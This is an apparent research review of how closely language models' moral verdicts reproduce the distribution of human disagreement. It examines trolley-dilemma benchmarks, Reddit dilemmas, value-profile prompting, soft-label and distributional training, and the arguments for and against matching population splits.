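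Asking the model to answer as several people with different backgrounds lowered the distance to 0.364, but this doesn't prove that the model has local knowledge. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave their own persona-based method the wrong country's profile, the distance rose by at most 0.003 on one Qwen model and by about 0.02 on a larger one. The distance also falls when a model's answers become less extreme, whichever country they are supposed to represent.

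Other evidence is similar. Powdthavee cites research by Haslett and colleagues in which leading models' values were closer to those of Western populations than to those of Chinese people, and giving the models a Chinese persona or prompting them in Chinese reduced this difference only slightly. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models understated how much countries differ on moral questions, and that multilingual models did no better than models trained on one language. Some of the models it tested were as old as GPT-2, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. The accuracy of models' estimates of public opinion has also varied by country, as in the survey of family values in 32 countries.

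A fair comparison would give a model the same dilemmas in Spanish and English, each in versions that name Spain, Mexico or no country, and compare its answers with those of Spanish and Mexican players. If naming Mexico moved the answers toward those of Mexican players in both languages, the model would encode some information about Mexico. If only the switch to Spanish changed the answers, and by the same amount for both countries, the cause would more likely be the wording or the language itself.

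### Newer models

The models in the two 2024 studies are now old, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto compared their 52 models only with worldwide averages. The seven open-weight models that Dao-Sy and colleagues tested are mostly newer and include one from the Gemma 4 family. Without any adjustment, these models' average distances from each country's players ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. These distances aren't comparable with the original MultiTP scores, because Dao-Sy and colleagues used 310 dilemmas per country and read the models' probabilities instead of taking a single answer.

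Phi-4's distance was 0.27 for Brazilian players, 0.40 for Japanese players, 0.50 for Americans and 0.62 for Ethiopians, so the results don't show a simple bias toward the United States. But a small distance can also mean that both the country's preferences and the model's are mild.

Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts were the furthest from people's, even though a closely related model had the best score in MultiTP. Its share for sparing the larger group was always below the human figure, by an average of 59 percentage points. This reversal again suggests that the setup matters at least as much as the model. Dao-Sy and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama, which may also have contributed.

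### What temperature 0 leaves out

At temperature 0, a model gives one answer to each prompt, so the percentages from Jin, Vida and their colleagues are shares of dilemmas, not of repeated answers to the same dilemma. A figure of 80% for Llama 3.1 70B would mean that it spares the larger group in about 80% of the vignettes and the smaller group in the rest. Jin and colleagues' data therefore can't support their claim that this model captures nuances probabilistically. A human figure of 75%, by contrast, partly reflects disagreement between players who saw similar dilemmas.

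As with the worldwide AMCEs, a model can match a country's average without matching the split on any single vignette. Temperature-0 answers can therefore show which way a model leans in each language, but not whether it reproduces disagreement among the people of a country. Dao-Sy and colleagues recorded probabilities that give a split for each dilemma, but they averaged them over dilemmas before comparing them with human data.

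Testing disagreement within a country would require votes from people in that country on individual dilemmas, and the Moral Machine has far too few for most countries. A country with 101 players who each judged 13 dilemmas has about 1,300 decisions. Roughly 200 of these concern age, spread over thousands of possible dilemmas. That is enough to estimate the national share for sparing the young to within a few percentage points, but not to show how people divided on any one dilemma. A better study would choose a few dozen dilemmas, have native speakers translate them, collect at least 100 votes on each in every country, and sample each model repeatedly on the same text.

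## Attempts to bring the model's spread closer to people's

Raising a model's temperature makes its verdicts more varied on every dilemma, including the ones people agree about. A better remedy would add variety mainly where people are divided. Researchers have tried to do this by giving a model different values to reason from each time it answers, and by training models on human votes or survey answers.

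### A different set of values for each answer

Russo and colleagues found that models justify their verdicts on the rewritten Reddit dilemmas with a narrower range of values than people do. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs.

Some people may object to the refusal to pay for the brother's tuition because they put family loyalty first, while others accept it because they put their own children first. A model might produce the same disagreement if it received different priorities each time it answered. Russo and colleagues turned this idea into a method called **Dynamic Moral Profiling**, which has these steps:

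1. Extract the values from the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts. This produced 3,783 expressions, many of them very specific, such as the emotional well-being of a particular brother. Clustering software, GPT-4o-mini and five human reviewers reduced them to 60 values, including autonomy, family and punctuality.
2. Count how often each value appears in people's reasons across the whole dataset. Call these frequencies G₀.
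3. Give each topic its own distribution over the 60 values, Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). The number α controls how closely a topic follows the overall frequencies, and the main results use α = 10.
4. For each human vote on a dilemma, draw a profile from the topic's distribution. A profile consists of a few values, such as the three most important, with weights that add up to 1.
5. Put the profile in the prompt, tell the model to judge the dilemma entirely by it, and count the answer as one vote.

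For the tuition dilemma, one profile might give parental responsibility a weight of 0.5, stability 0.3 and autonomy 0.2, which would favor the refusal. Another might give family 0.6, loyalty 0.2 and care 0.2, which would count against it. (These weights are invented.) In the case of the man who shut the door on a salesperson, most profiles should lead to the same verdict. So the method could add disagreement where people's values conflict without adding it elsewhere, which a higher temperature can't do.

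The table compares the average error, in percentage points, with that of the panel of models, the most accurate earlier method.

| Dilemmas | Panel | With value profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,618 | 22 | 8 |
| The most divided | 31 | 5 |
| 300 new ones from the same forum | 24 | 11 |

The models' reasons also became more varied, with the ten most common values falling from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%. This change is less impressive than the change in verdicts, because the prompt specifies which values the model should use.

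### An error that looks too small

The error of 5 points on divided dilemmas is hard to reconcile with the number of answers. Russo and colleagues don't report a check of this, but the arithmetic is short. The dataset's 51,776 votes work out at exactly 32 per dilemma, and the model answered once per vote. Suppose that 55% of the voters accept an act, and the model's chance of accepting it is also exactly 55%. Its 32 answers will still miss by about 0.8 × √(0.55 × 0.45/32), or 7 points, on average. (The 10 points calculated earlier for a perfect model also included the noise in the human votes.)

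Luck is a poor explanation for the lower figure. The most divided band has 324 dilemmas, so chance would typically move its average by only about 0.3 points. Several other explanations are possible:

- The divided dilemmas may have had more answers, since an average error of 5 points is possible with about 64 answers each. But a total of exactly 32 per dilemma suggests that they all had the same number. The paper also gives an average of 42 repliers per post, and 42 answers would still leave an error of about 6 points.
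- Russo and colleagues may have pooled answers from several runs. When they compared values of α, they ran the method ten times for each, and pooling ten runs would cut the noise to about 2 points. Averaging the errors of the ten runs, which is what the paper describes, would not reduce it.
- The profiles may have been less random than the published method implies. If they covered the values in fixed proportions, the model's shares would vary less than those of independent answers.
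- The 5 points may come from comparing average shares over many dilemmas, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. The paper's own formula takes the gap on each dilemma separately.

It doesn't help to suppose that the profiles leaked information about the votes, because the 7 points already assume a perfect match.

The average error of 8 points over all dilemmas is more believable. Sampling noise is smaller when people agree, so the equivalent minimum for the whole dataset is 5 to 6 points. The 11-point error on new dilemmas is a better guide to future performance, because Russo and colleagues picked α by testing five values on the original dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the error was 8.0 points with α at 10, 13.7 at 5 and 11.6 at 20.

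### Would random variation do as well?

The profiles make the model's answers more varied, and almost any extra variety helps on divided dilemmas. In the most divided band, flipping a coin 32 times for each dilemma would give an average error of about 8 points, compared with the panel's 31. Most of the improvement in that band could therefore have come without any information about values.

The same explanation doesn't work for the whole dataset, where guessing 50% every time has an error of about 25 points. Even a model that gave the majority's verdict in 75% of its 32 answers on every dilemma would be off by about 14 points. To average 8 points, a model has to split its verdicts more on some dilemmas than on others, and mostly on the ones where people disagree more.

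The reported errors suggest that the method adds some disagreement where people have little. If the average error is 8 points overall and 5 in the most divided band, it must be about 9 across the other four bands, even though sampling noise is lower there.

The error's sensitivity to α is another reason to test for random variation. If Russo and colleagues had fitted each topic's distribution to the reasons people gave, α would hardly matter. With 50 topics, for instance, each would have about 1,000 written reasons, and raising α from 10 to 20 would be like adding ten mentions of values. Yet this change raised the error by 3.6 points. The topic distributions may have been largely random draws around the overall frequencies, so that the differences between topics came partly from chance.

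The closest thing to a control in the paper is a version that replaces the 60 values with the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty. It used the same sampling procedure and did no better than the earlier methods, which is evidence that varying the prompt alone isn't enough. But this version also added much less variety, because there are only 20 ways to choose three categories from six, compared with 34,220 ways to choose three values from 60.

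A better control would draw the same 60 values with equal probability, or use profiles from the wrong topic. Irrelevant text in a prompt can shift a small model's verdicts considerably, so even a meaningless profile could have an effect. The comparison should also use the same model with and without profiles. The paper instead compares the method with a panel of ten models, and doesn't name the model that answered with the profiles.

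Dao-Sy and colleagues tested their method for trolley dilemmas against random variation. The method runs each dilemma with four personas from a country (three age groups and a national average) and moves the model's answer toward the average of the personas' answers. The adjustment is smaller when the personas disagree. The method also pulls each answer toward earlier answers for the same country. It reduced the distance between the model's answers and each country's average preferences by 10% to 24% on six of the seven models and by 3% on the smallest. It did better than MC-Dropout, which varies a model's answers by randomly switching off parts of its network, and than shifting all of a country's answers by a fixed amount.

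Random noise therefore can't explain the improvement. Dao-Sy and colleagues switched off each part of the method in turn and found that most of the gain came from the personas and from the pull toward earlier answers for the same country. But these results concern average preferences, so they don't show whether the method reproduces the split on any one dilemma.

### Several views in one reply

Value profiles need many answers to produce a spread, but a person who asks a chatbot about a moral dilemma usually reads only one. Russo and colleagues raised this problem in the first version of their paper. In the published version, they tested having the model merge the reasoning from several profiles into a single reply meant to cover the range of reasonable views.

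One hundred people each saw five dilemmas, with an ordinary reply and a merged one in random order. They rated the merged replies as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale). They also rated them slightly higher for usefulness, clarity, acceptability and safety, but none of these four differences was statistically significant.

Participants preferred the merged reply to the ordinary one in 51.6% of comparisons. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.032), but that p-value is hard to reproduce. With 500 comparisons, the split would be 258 to 242, and a standard binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.5. The study is good evidence that people notice the extra perspectives, but not that they prefer them.

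It also didn't test whether readers learned how opinion was divided. For a dilemma that divides people 95/5, a merged reply could give the two sides equal space and leave readers thinking people were evenly split. One way to check would be to ask readers afterward what share of people would accept the act.

### Training on the votes

Training can change a model's answers without special prompts. The usual method trains a model on each item's majority label, which makes the model confident even where the vote was close. Lourie and colleagues compared this method with three that use all the votes in Scruples.

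The simplest method trains the model on **soft labels**, which are the vote shares. If eight people vote 5 to 3, the model gets the best score by predicting 62.5% and 37.5%. The second method treats each vote as a separate training example, so a story with 1,000 votes has 125 times as much influence as one with eight.

The third method, the **Dirichlet-multinomial loss**, also lets a model express how sure it is about the split. The model produces a positive number aⱼ for each verdict instead of a share. If A is the sum of these numbers, the predicted share for verdict j is aⱼ/A. A larger A means that the model is more certain of that share. For n votes, of which yⱼ went to verdict j, the loss is:

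loss = −log [ Γ(A)/Γ(n + A) × Π Γ(yⱼ + aⱼ)/Γ(aⱼ) ]

Here Π means multiplying over the verdicts, Γ is the gamma function (an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole), and the formula leaves out a constant that is the same for every model. The loss is low when the model made the actual votes likely. Two models can both predict an even split and still expect very different votes:

| Numbers for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" | Predicted share | Chance that five voters all say "acceptable" | Chance that they split 3 to 2 for "acceptable" |
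|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 3% | 31% |

The first model treats every result of the vote as equally likely. The second puts most of its probability on the public being split about evenly, so it scores better than the first if the vote is 3 to 2 and much worse if the vote is unanimous. With only one voter, both models would give each verdict a 50% chance, so a model can learn the difference only from items with several votes.

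The gains in 2020 were small. On the development set of anecdotes, RoBERTa's cross-entropy was 1.043 after training on majority labels and 1.027 with either soft labels or the Dirichlet-multinomial loss. Training on vote counts raised it to 1.045, probably because the most popular stories dominated the training. On the pairs of actions, all three methods lowered cross-entropy from 0.578 to 0.570. These improvements closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect model's estimated score on the anecdotes and 10% on the pairs.

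The scores are still informative because Lourie and colleagues adjusted every model's temperature before scoring it. This had already reduced the overconfidence of the models trained on majority labels, and training on the votes improved the scores further. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss scored no better than soft labels, but the scores measure only the predicted shares, not how sure the model was of them.

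Soft labels can also look better than they are if a study collects new votes to make them, because those votes may correct mistakes in the old labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the effect of soft labels from the effect of these corrections by comparing soft labels with majority labels from the same new annotations of handwritten digits. Soft labels improved accuracy somewhat, but their main benefit was more realistic uncertainty about difficult images. Lourie and colleagues also took both kinds of label from the same votes, so their comparison doesn't have this problem.

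### Newer models and unseen questions

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, applied soft-label training to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. The data came from 1,506 questions in US opinion surveys, and Jo trained on 70% of them. The experiment includes the kind of control that Dynamic Moral Profiling lacks. The figures are average earth mover's distances:

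| Method | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Trained model, on unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question, chosen using the human answers | 0.11 |

Making all the answers less certain by the same amount produced more than half of the improvement, so any study that leaves out this comparison may overstate how much the model learned from training. The trained model did better than this and came close to a method that had access to the correct answers.

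Jo also trained the model on one subject at a time, such as religion or technology, and tested it on others. The fit improved for all but one combination of subjects, and it improved most when the subjects were related, such as politics and trust in institutions. But Jo compared these results only with the original model. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to spread answers out in general, which would help on almost any subject.

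Training also made the model worse at multiple-choice questions on most of the general knowledge subjects shown. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* did better on those questions, but it cut off about one in three short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. These side effects might be smaller in a larger model.

Huang, Li and Shao, in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, argue that ordinary training mostly reproduces the distributions in the training data. Their method also trains a model on how answers change from one background to another. This could matter for moral votes, because a model that has learned the average Reddit split won't necessarily predict how a different group would vote.

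### Looking up related survey answers

Evi-DA, from Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, aims to predict opinion in a given country, including on subjects that the training didn't cover. It works like this:

1. For each question in the World Values Survey, record how a country's respondents answered. For each answer, also record the typical values of the people who chose it, as low, medium or high on eight measures such as support for equality.
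2. When a new question comes in, find up to ten survey questions with similar wording.
3. Ask the model to label each possible answer to the new question as low, medium or high on the same eight measures.
4. Give the model these labels and the survey results, and ask it what share of the country's people would choose each answer.

In the trained version, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct labels, accurate shares and a valid format.

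Pham and colleagues tested the method on 2,203 questions from an international survey and on 200 newer questions about subjects the World Values Survey doesn't cover, such as music and food. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better), averaged over six open models.

| Method | International survey | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Token probabilities, after training on survey answers | 0.24 | 0.30 |
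| Stated proportions | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Evi-DA without training | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Evi-DA with training | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement came from the survey data and the value labels rather than from training. On the new subjects, training helped four of the six models and made the two others worse. The two ingredients also seem to depend on each other. Without the survey results, the divergence was 0.44, worse than simply asking for proportions. Without the value labels it was 0.34, only slightly better than asking. (The paper gives 0.40, but its scores for the six models average 0.34.)

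A divergence of 0.23 is still large. With two possible answers, it is roughly the gap between an even split and a 97/3 split. Pham and colleagues don't report the score for a baseline that gives every answer an equal share, so we can't tell how much better the method is than an uninformed guess.

Training improved the largest Qwen model's predictions in all five countries tested, but it barely changed the gap between the United States and Vietnam. The divergence fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for the United States and from 0.43 to 0.31 for Vietnam, so the gap went from 0.20 to 0.19. The paper nevertheless concludes that training made the model much less biased toward Western countries.

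### The data each remedy needs

These studies used different measures, so their scores can't be ranked against one another, but their methods can be compared by the human data they require and their results on new material.

| Remedy | Human data needed | Result on new material |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Moral Profiling | written reasons for many verdicts, sorted by topic | error of 11 points on new dilemmas from the same forum, against 24 for the panel |
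| One adjusted temperature | a sample of questions with known splits | helps on average, but can't tell divided questions from settled ones |
| Training on vote shares | several votes on each of many items | small gains on moral votes in 2020, larger ones on opinion questions in 2026 |
| Evi-DA | a large survey of each country | better than asking for proportions, even on new subjects and without training |
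| Personas from Dao-Sy and colleagues | survey profiles of each country, but no moral votes | closer to national averages on trolley dilemmas; individual splits not tested |

Dynamic Moral Profiling is convenient for a forum where people explain their votes, because it needs no training and no votes on the new dilemma. It would be harder to use with the Moral Machine, whose players gave no reasons. A useful training set needs thousands of vote shares, though these are easier to collect than reasons. Evi-DA depends on finding survey questions related to the new one, and a national survey is unlikely to contain much about something as specific as parsley on a roommate's eggs.

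Evi-DA improves a model's estimate of what people think but doesn't change the model's own moral verdicts. Value profiles change the verdicts, but only when someone includes a profile in the prompt. Training on vote shares can change the verdicts that ordinary users receive, if their questions resemble the training examples.

It is also easier for a model to generalize to new dilemmas from the same forum than to a different population. A stronger test would be to train a current model on Reddit vote shares, then compare it with the same model with only its temperature adjusted, both on new Reddit dilemmas and on scenarios rated by a national sample. If the trained model outperformed the temperature-adjusted one on Reddit but not on the national sample, it would have learned how Reddit users vote rather than how people in general disagree.

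## What a matching spread shows, and whether it is the right goal

Suppose a model calls the refusal to pay for a brother's graduate school acceptable on 60 tries out of 100, and 60 out of 100 people do the same. The 60 people who accept the refusal may be thinking of the writer's duty to the children, and the other 40 of family loyalty. The model may have weighed the same things, or it may be near a tie for unrelated reasons and choose at random. The shares match in both cases, but if the model is choosing at random, they would probably differ once the story changed. If the brother promised to repay the money, some of the 60 people would change their minds, while the model would still accept the refusal about 60 times.

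### Equal verdicts, unequal reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* used 500 short items from the ETHICS benchmark, 100 from each of five areas of ethics. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each item. In three of the areas, the people and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list that included harm, broken promises and disrespect.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items, but their reasons matched less well. In the table, the rows marked "principles" show the number of reasons both judges chose divided by the number either chose. The rows marked "main reason" show how often both judges chose the same main reason.

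| | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs, principles | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Excuses, principles | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Excuses, main reason | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Claims about fairness, main reason | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

People agree so little with each other about reasons that models agree with them only modestly less. The reasons given by a person and a model overlap 11% to 17% less than those given by two people.

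In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse that they stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. More generally, people's most common main reason for judging excuses was "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57%).

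There were only five annotators, all from broadly Central European backgrounds, so one person's understanding of "irrelevant" could shift these figures noticeably. The paper also acknowledges that the reasons models state may not be what produced their verdicts. It provides good evidence that a model can agree with people's verdicts while giving different reasons, but weaker evidence that models moralize more than people in general.

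The study also did not test models on dilemmas that divide people evenly. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88% of the time, which implies that only about 18% of items split the three annotators. A closer test would take a dilemma that divides people 60/40 and compare each side's reasons with the reasons a model gives when it reaches the same verdict.

Another approach is to change the story and see whether the model's verdicts move as people's do. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature* on testing models' moral abilities, explained the idea in UAB Reporter (2026). A competent judge should react differently to a lie if it protects a surprise party, but not if it was told on a Monday instead of a Tuesday. In their survey on 20 MoralChoice scenarios, Sauter and Schirmer found that how well a model matched people's verdicts on the original scenarios was only partly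 related to whether it shifted as they did when the context changed. Models often followed people's shifts for one kind of context but not for another. Twenty scenarios is a small sample, but the result suggests that a match on one version of a dilemma may not carry over to the next.

### The narrower range of values

In the written reasons that Russo and colleagues collected, each group's ten most common values made up 81.6% of value mentions for models and 35.2% for people. Nine values appear on both lists, so the models mostly cite values that are also common among people, but rely on them far more heavily. Three of these shared values account for about three-quarters of the gap: autonomy (22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's), care (12.7% and 3.9%) and well-being (10.9% and 2.2%).

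Russo and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the values mentioned for each dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was widest on dilemmas that divided people.

This gap within dilemmas is smaller than the gap across the whole dataset. The published shares imply that the pooled entropy of all mentions is about 0.9 or more for people and 0.7 or less for models. People may therefore bring up different values in different dilemmas, while models bring up autonomy and care in almost all of them. Small samples probably explain part of the difference between the two gaps, because 32 comments can't show the full variety of 60 values, and this lowers the entropy within dilemmas more for people than for models.

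Using software to extract the values may have affected both figures. Its first clusters of similar expressions overlapped heavily, and GPT-4o-mini and the human reviewers then refined them. If the software handles the models' tidy prose well but scatters people's slang and sarcasm across many labels, it will exaggerate the variety of people's values. Merging "care" with "compassion" would also change the top-ten shares.

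*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports that, on a related annotation task, models labeled 59% of 150 passages as moralizing, although only 49% were. People could check the values by labeling a sample of comments and model answers without knowing which were which.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The 50 values outside the models' top ten made up 18.4% of the models' mentions and at least 64.8% of people's, so on average their share was at least 3.5 times as large among people. Yet in the paper's list of the values that models underuse most, the largest difference is for inclusivity, which people mentioned only 41% more often. Both figures could be right if the 41% compares raw counts and the models mentioned at least 2.5 times as many values in total as people did. The direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

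Models can also identify more considerations than they usually mention. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models analyzed 100 of these dilemmas, they scored between 68% and 72% against the philosophers' lists. When they wrote their own lists of what to cover, they included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content.

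On another 100 dilemmas, chosen to favor the philosophers, lists from 11 models included 5,748 points that the philosophers had left out and missed 2,542 that the philosophers had made. Other models scored the lists, perhaps too generously, since even the tiny Llama 3.2 3B was credited with 81% of the philosophers' content. Still, a short answer that draws on few values is weak evidence that the model can't recognize other values.

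### What a judge weighs and how strongly it reacts

A model can differ from people because it weighs different concerns, or because it weighs the same ones too strongly or too weakly. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, tried to separate the two by comparing 40 models with people who had rated online comments for hate speech. Chun scored 3,032 comments on six moral dimensions, then estimated how much each dimension influenced each judge's ratings of comments about a particular group. From these estimates, Chun calculated how well each judge's concerns matched those of people overall, and how much too strongly or weakly the judge weighed them.

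People who weighed the usual concerns also tended to react with the usual strength. As the match in concerns rose from 0 to 1, the fitted error in strength fell by 1.32 for people but by only 0.27 for models. Chun concludes that the two go together in people but that models can show one without the other, possibly because they learn moral concepts and the strength of their responses at different stages of training.

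The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Chun's measure of strength also rises when two judges react equally strongly to different concerns, so the line could be steeper for people only because their reactions were stronger. The link is flatter in models but no less regular, since the models' results lay closer to their line (R² of 0.76) than people's did to theirs (0.56). Hate speech is also a narrow subject, and it is unknown whether the pattern holds for everyday dilemmas.

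The distinction still helps decide how to fix a mismatch. Suppose people split 60/40 over the tuition and a model splits 95/5. If the model weighs the same concerns as people but too strongly, a higher temperature could help. If it ignores family loyalty, a higher temperature would add random variation without adding the missing reason.

Some evidence suggests that models and people give different weight to different moral concerns. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing that a national sample of Americans had already rated. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. For almost every developer, the ratings of larger and more capable models were further from the public's.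 Kirgis calls the results preliminary and asks whether models should match the public at all.

### The case for matching

The main argument for matching is that one model may advise millions of people. If 1,000 people with the same tuition problem ask friends, about 400 will hear that refusing is wrong, but none will if they all ask a model that always sides with the majority. Russo and colleagues worry about this most in ambiguous dilemmas, where people are most likely to want advice.

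Averaging people's preferences doesn't give the minority its share either. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal to estimate how much each person cares about each feature of a dilemma, average these weights and have self-driving cars act on the result. In a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, the minority got its way in a smaller fraction of disputed cases than its share of the population, and that fraction shrank as the groups disagreed more.

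A simple geometric version shows why. Draw each group's priorities as an arrow of the same length, and assume that dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction. If α is the minority's share of the population and θ is the angle between the arrows, then the averaged arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's:

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, the results are:

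| How the system decides | Disputed cases or answers that go the minority's way |
|---|---|
| Follows the majority | 0% |
| Averages priorities that are nearly opposed (150° apart) | 13% |
| Averages priorities that are unrelated (90° apart) | 26% |
| Matches the votes | 30% |

Averaging is also open to manipulation. Feffer and colleagues found that if the groups misreport their preferences to gain an advantage, the majority wins every dispute whenever the outcome is stable.

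*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes the political argument that no theory is well enough established to settle people's disagreements about norms, so building one set of norms into a model may give some people illegitimate authority over others. This counts against letting a developer pick the verdict, but it doesn't establish that the model should match the spread of human verdicts, because a public debate or an elected body could also decide how the model should behave.

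### The case against

Popular views can be wrong. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about how a model should behave but not as the final standard, because preferences can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. If 30% of people approve of a cruel act, a model that matches the population's spread will approve of it in 30% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. That seems sensible, but the model would no longer match the population, and someone would have to decide which answers are reasonable.

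Matching also helps individual users less than the argument about millions of people suggests, because each user typically sees only one answer. If a model matches a 60/40 split, two users with the same problem will get opposite verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and neither will know that the other verdict was possible. The minority view reaches 40% of users, but they don't hear the majority view. The problem is worse when a model makes decisions, because people in identical situations would be treated differently by chance. A lottery can be fair if everyone knows it is one, but a user who asks for a moral judgment has no reason to expect a random answer.

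The right answer also depends on which population was polled. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that data from a single national platform can be useful if researchers name the population. That works for a study of Reddit voters, but a chatbot with users in every country has no obvious population to match, and its developer would make a moral and political choice by picking one.

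These objections don't show that a majority-following model is better. Majorities can be wrong too, and following one also requires choosing a population. The problem of the single draw is more specific to matching.

### Three ways to reflect disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish matching a population from two other aims. One is to present the whole range of reasonable views in a single answer, which they call Overton pluralism after the political term for the range of acceptable opinions. The other is to adapt faithfully to a stated viewpoint, which they call steerable pluralism. Applied to the tuition dilemma, the aims lead to different replies:

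| Aim | What a user would see | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution | "acceptable" in 60% of conversations and "unacceptable" in 40% | choosing a population; repeating harmful views as often as people hold them |
| Present the range | both views and their reasons, in one reply | deciding which views are reasonable; making a fringe view look as popular as a common one |
| Adapt to a viewpoint | for a user who puts family loyalty first, an answer that follows from it | deciding which viewpoints to allow; reducing groups to stereotypes |

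A model can't fully achieve all of these at once. If it always sets out both views on the tuition, it doesn't match people who mostly pick a side.

Presenting the range avoids the random draw, but researchers still have to choose a population. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it, so the range depends on whom researchers ask. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore calls for benchmarks to record who judged each view reasonable.

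A neutral tone is also weak evidence that an answer covers the range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more legitimate viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. A bland reply can leave out the arguments that people on each side care about.

Adapting to a viewpoint is the easiest aim to defend when the user asks for it, as when a religious person asks what their tradition implies. But it doesn't tell users how many people disagree with them. A user who gets answers only from their own viewpoint may know less about the disagreement than one who gets a random verdict.

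### Does the lost variety reappear within one answer?

Training a model to be an assistant usually makes its answers to the same question more alike. Sorensen and colleagues tested models on international survey questions and found that this training also moved the models' answers further from people's. For Llama 2 13B, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

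That may not mean the other views are gone. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) examined whether views once spread across separate answers now appeared together in a single answer. They asked 434 short questions on controversial topics to Llama 2 7B, before and after assistant training, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

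Before the training, most answers took one side and relatively few presented both. Afterward, most presented both, the five answers to a question were much more consistent, and answers were about 11 times as long. In a related test on 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues checked what the trained model's answers left out. When the untrained model's answers contained information missing from the trained model's, they tended to be unhelpful, so the training seemed to have removed little useful content.

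This is a plausible account of what happens when a model can answer freely. It also shows that tests requiring a verdict can miss variety in a model's answers. If a model would normally give both sides of the tuition case, making it choose "acceptable" or "unacceptable" removes the free-form answer, which is the only place that variety could appear.

The same may not be true of moral dilemmas, though. Lake and colleagues mainly tested one small model from 2023, and their questions were about disputed facts and opinions. One asked about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where presenting both sides as equally credible would be false balance. Their "both" category also doesn't show whether an answer reported how many people hold each view. The kidney experiments give some evidence against the idea, because models rarely chose to flip a coin even when they could.

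Researchers could test this directly by asking current models to answer everyday dilemmas in their own words and checking whether each answer includes the main reasons on both sides. If models give both sides mainly on the dilemmas that divide people, their uniform verdicts would be less worrying.

### Which uses need a matching spread

When a model stands in for survey respondents, its answers need to have the same spread as theirs would. A researcher testing a question before a poll will probably change the wording or add details, so the simulated answers also have to shift as people's do. A model that matches the original split for the wrong reasons could fail when the question changes. If the researcher needs only the overall percentages, asking the model to estimate them is usually more accurate than simulating respondents one at a time.

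An accurate account of the disagreement may be enough for moral advice. It would include roughly how people divide, the main reasons on each side and the population the estimate describes. It should also leave real conflicts visible. *Justice After Identity* warns that models may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree, which could be as misleading as a one-sided verdict.

Evaluating this kind of advice requires different measurements. Researchers could compare the percentages in a reply with actual votes, and its reasons with those voters gave. They would also need to check what readers conclude from the reply, since accurate percentages are of little use if readers treat them as proof that the majority is right.

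Advice of this kind can still include a recommendation, which can be the same for every user. A model's answer could always be that refusing to pay the brother's tuition is acceptable, with a note that about four in ten people would disagree and an explanation of why.
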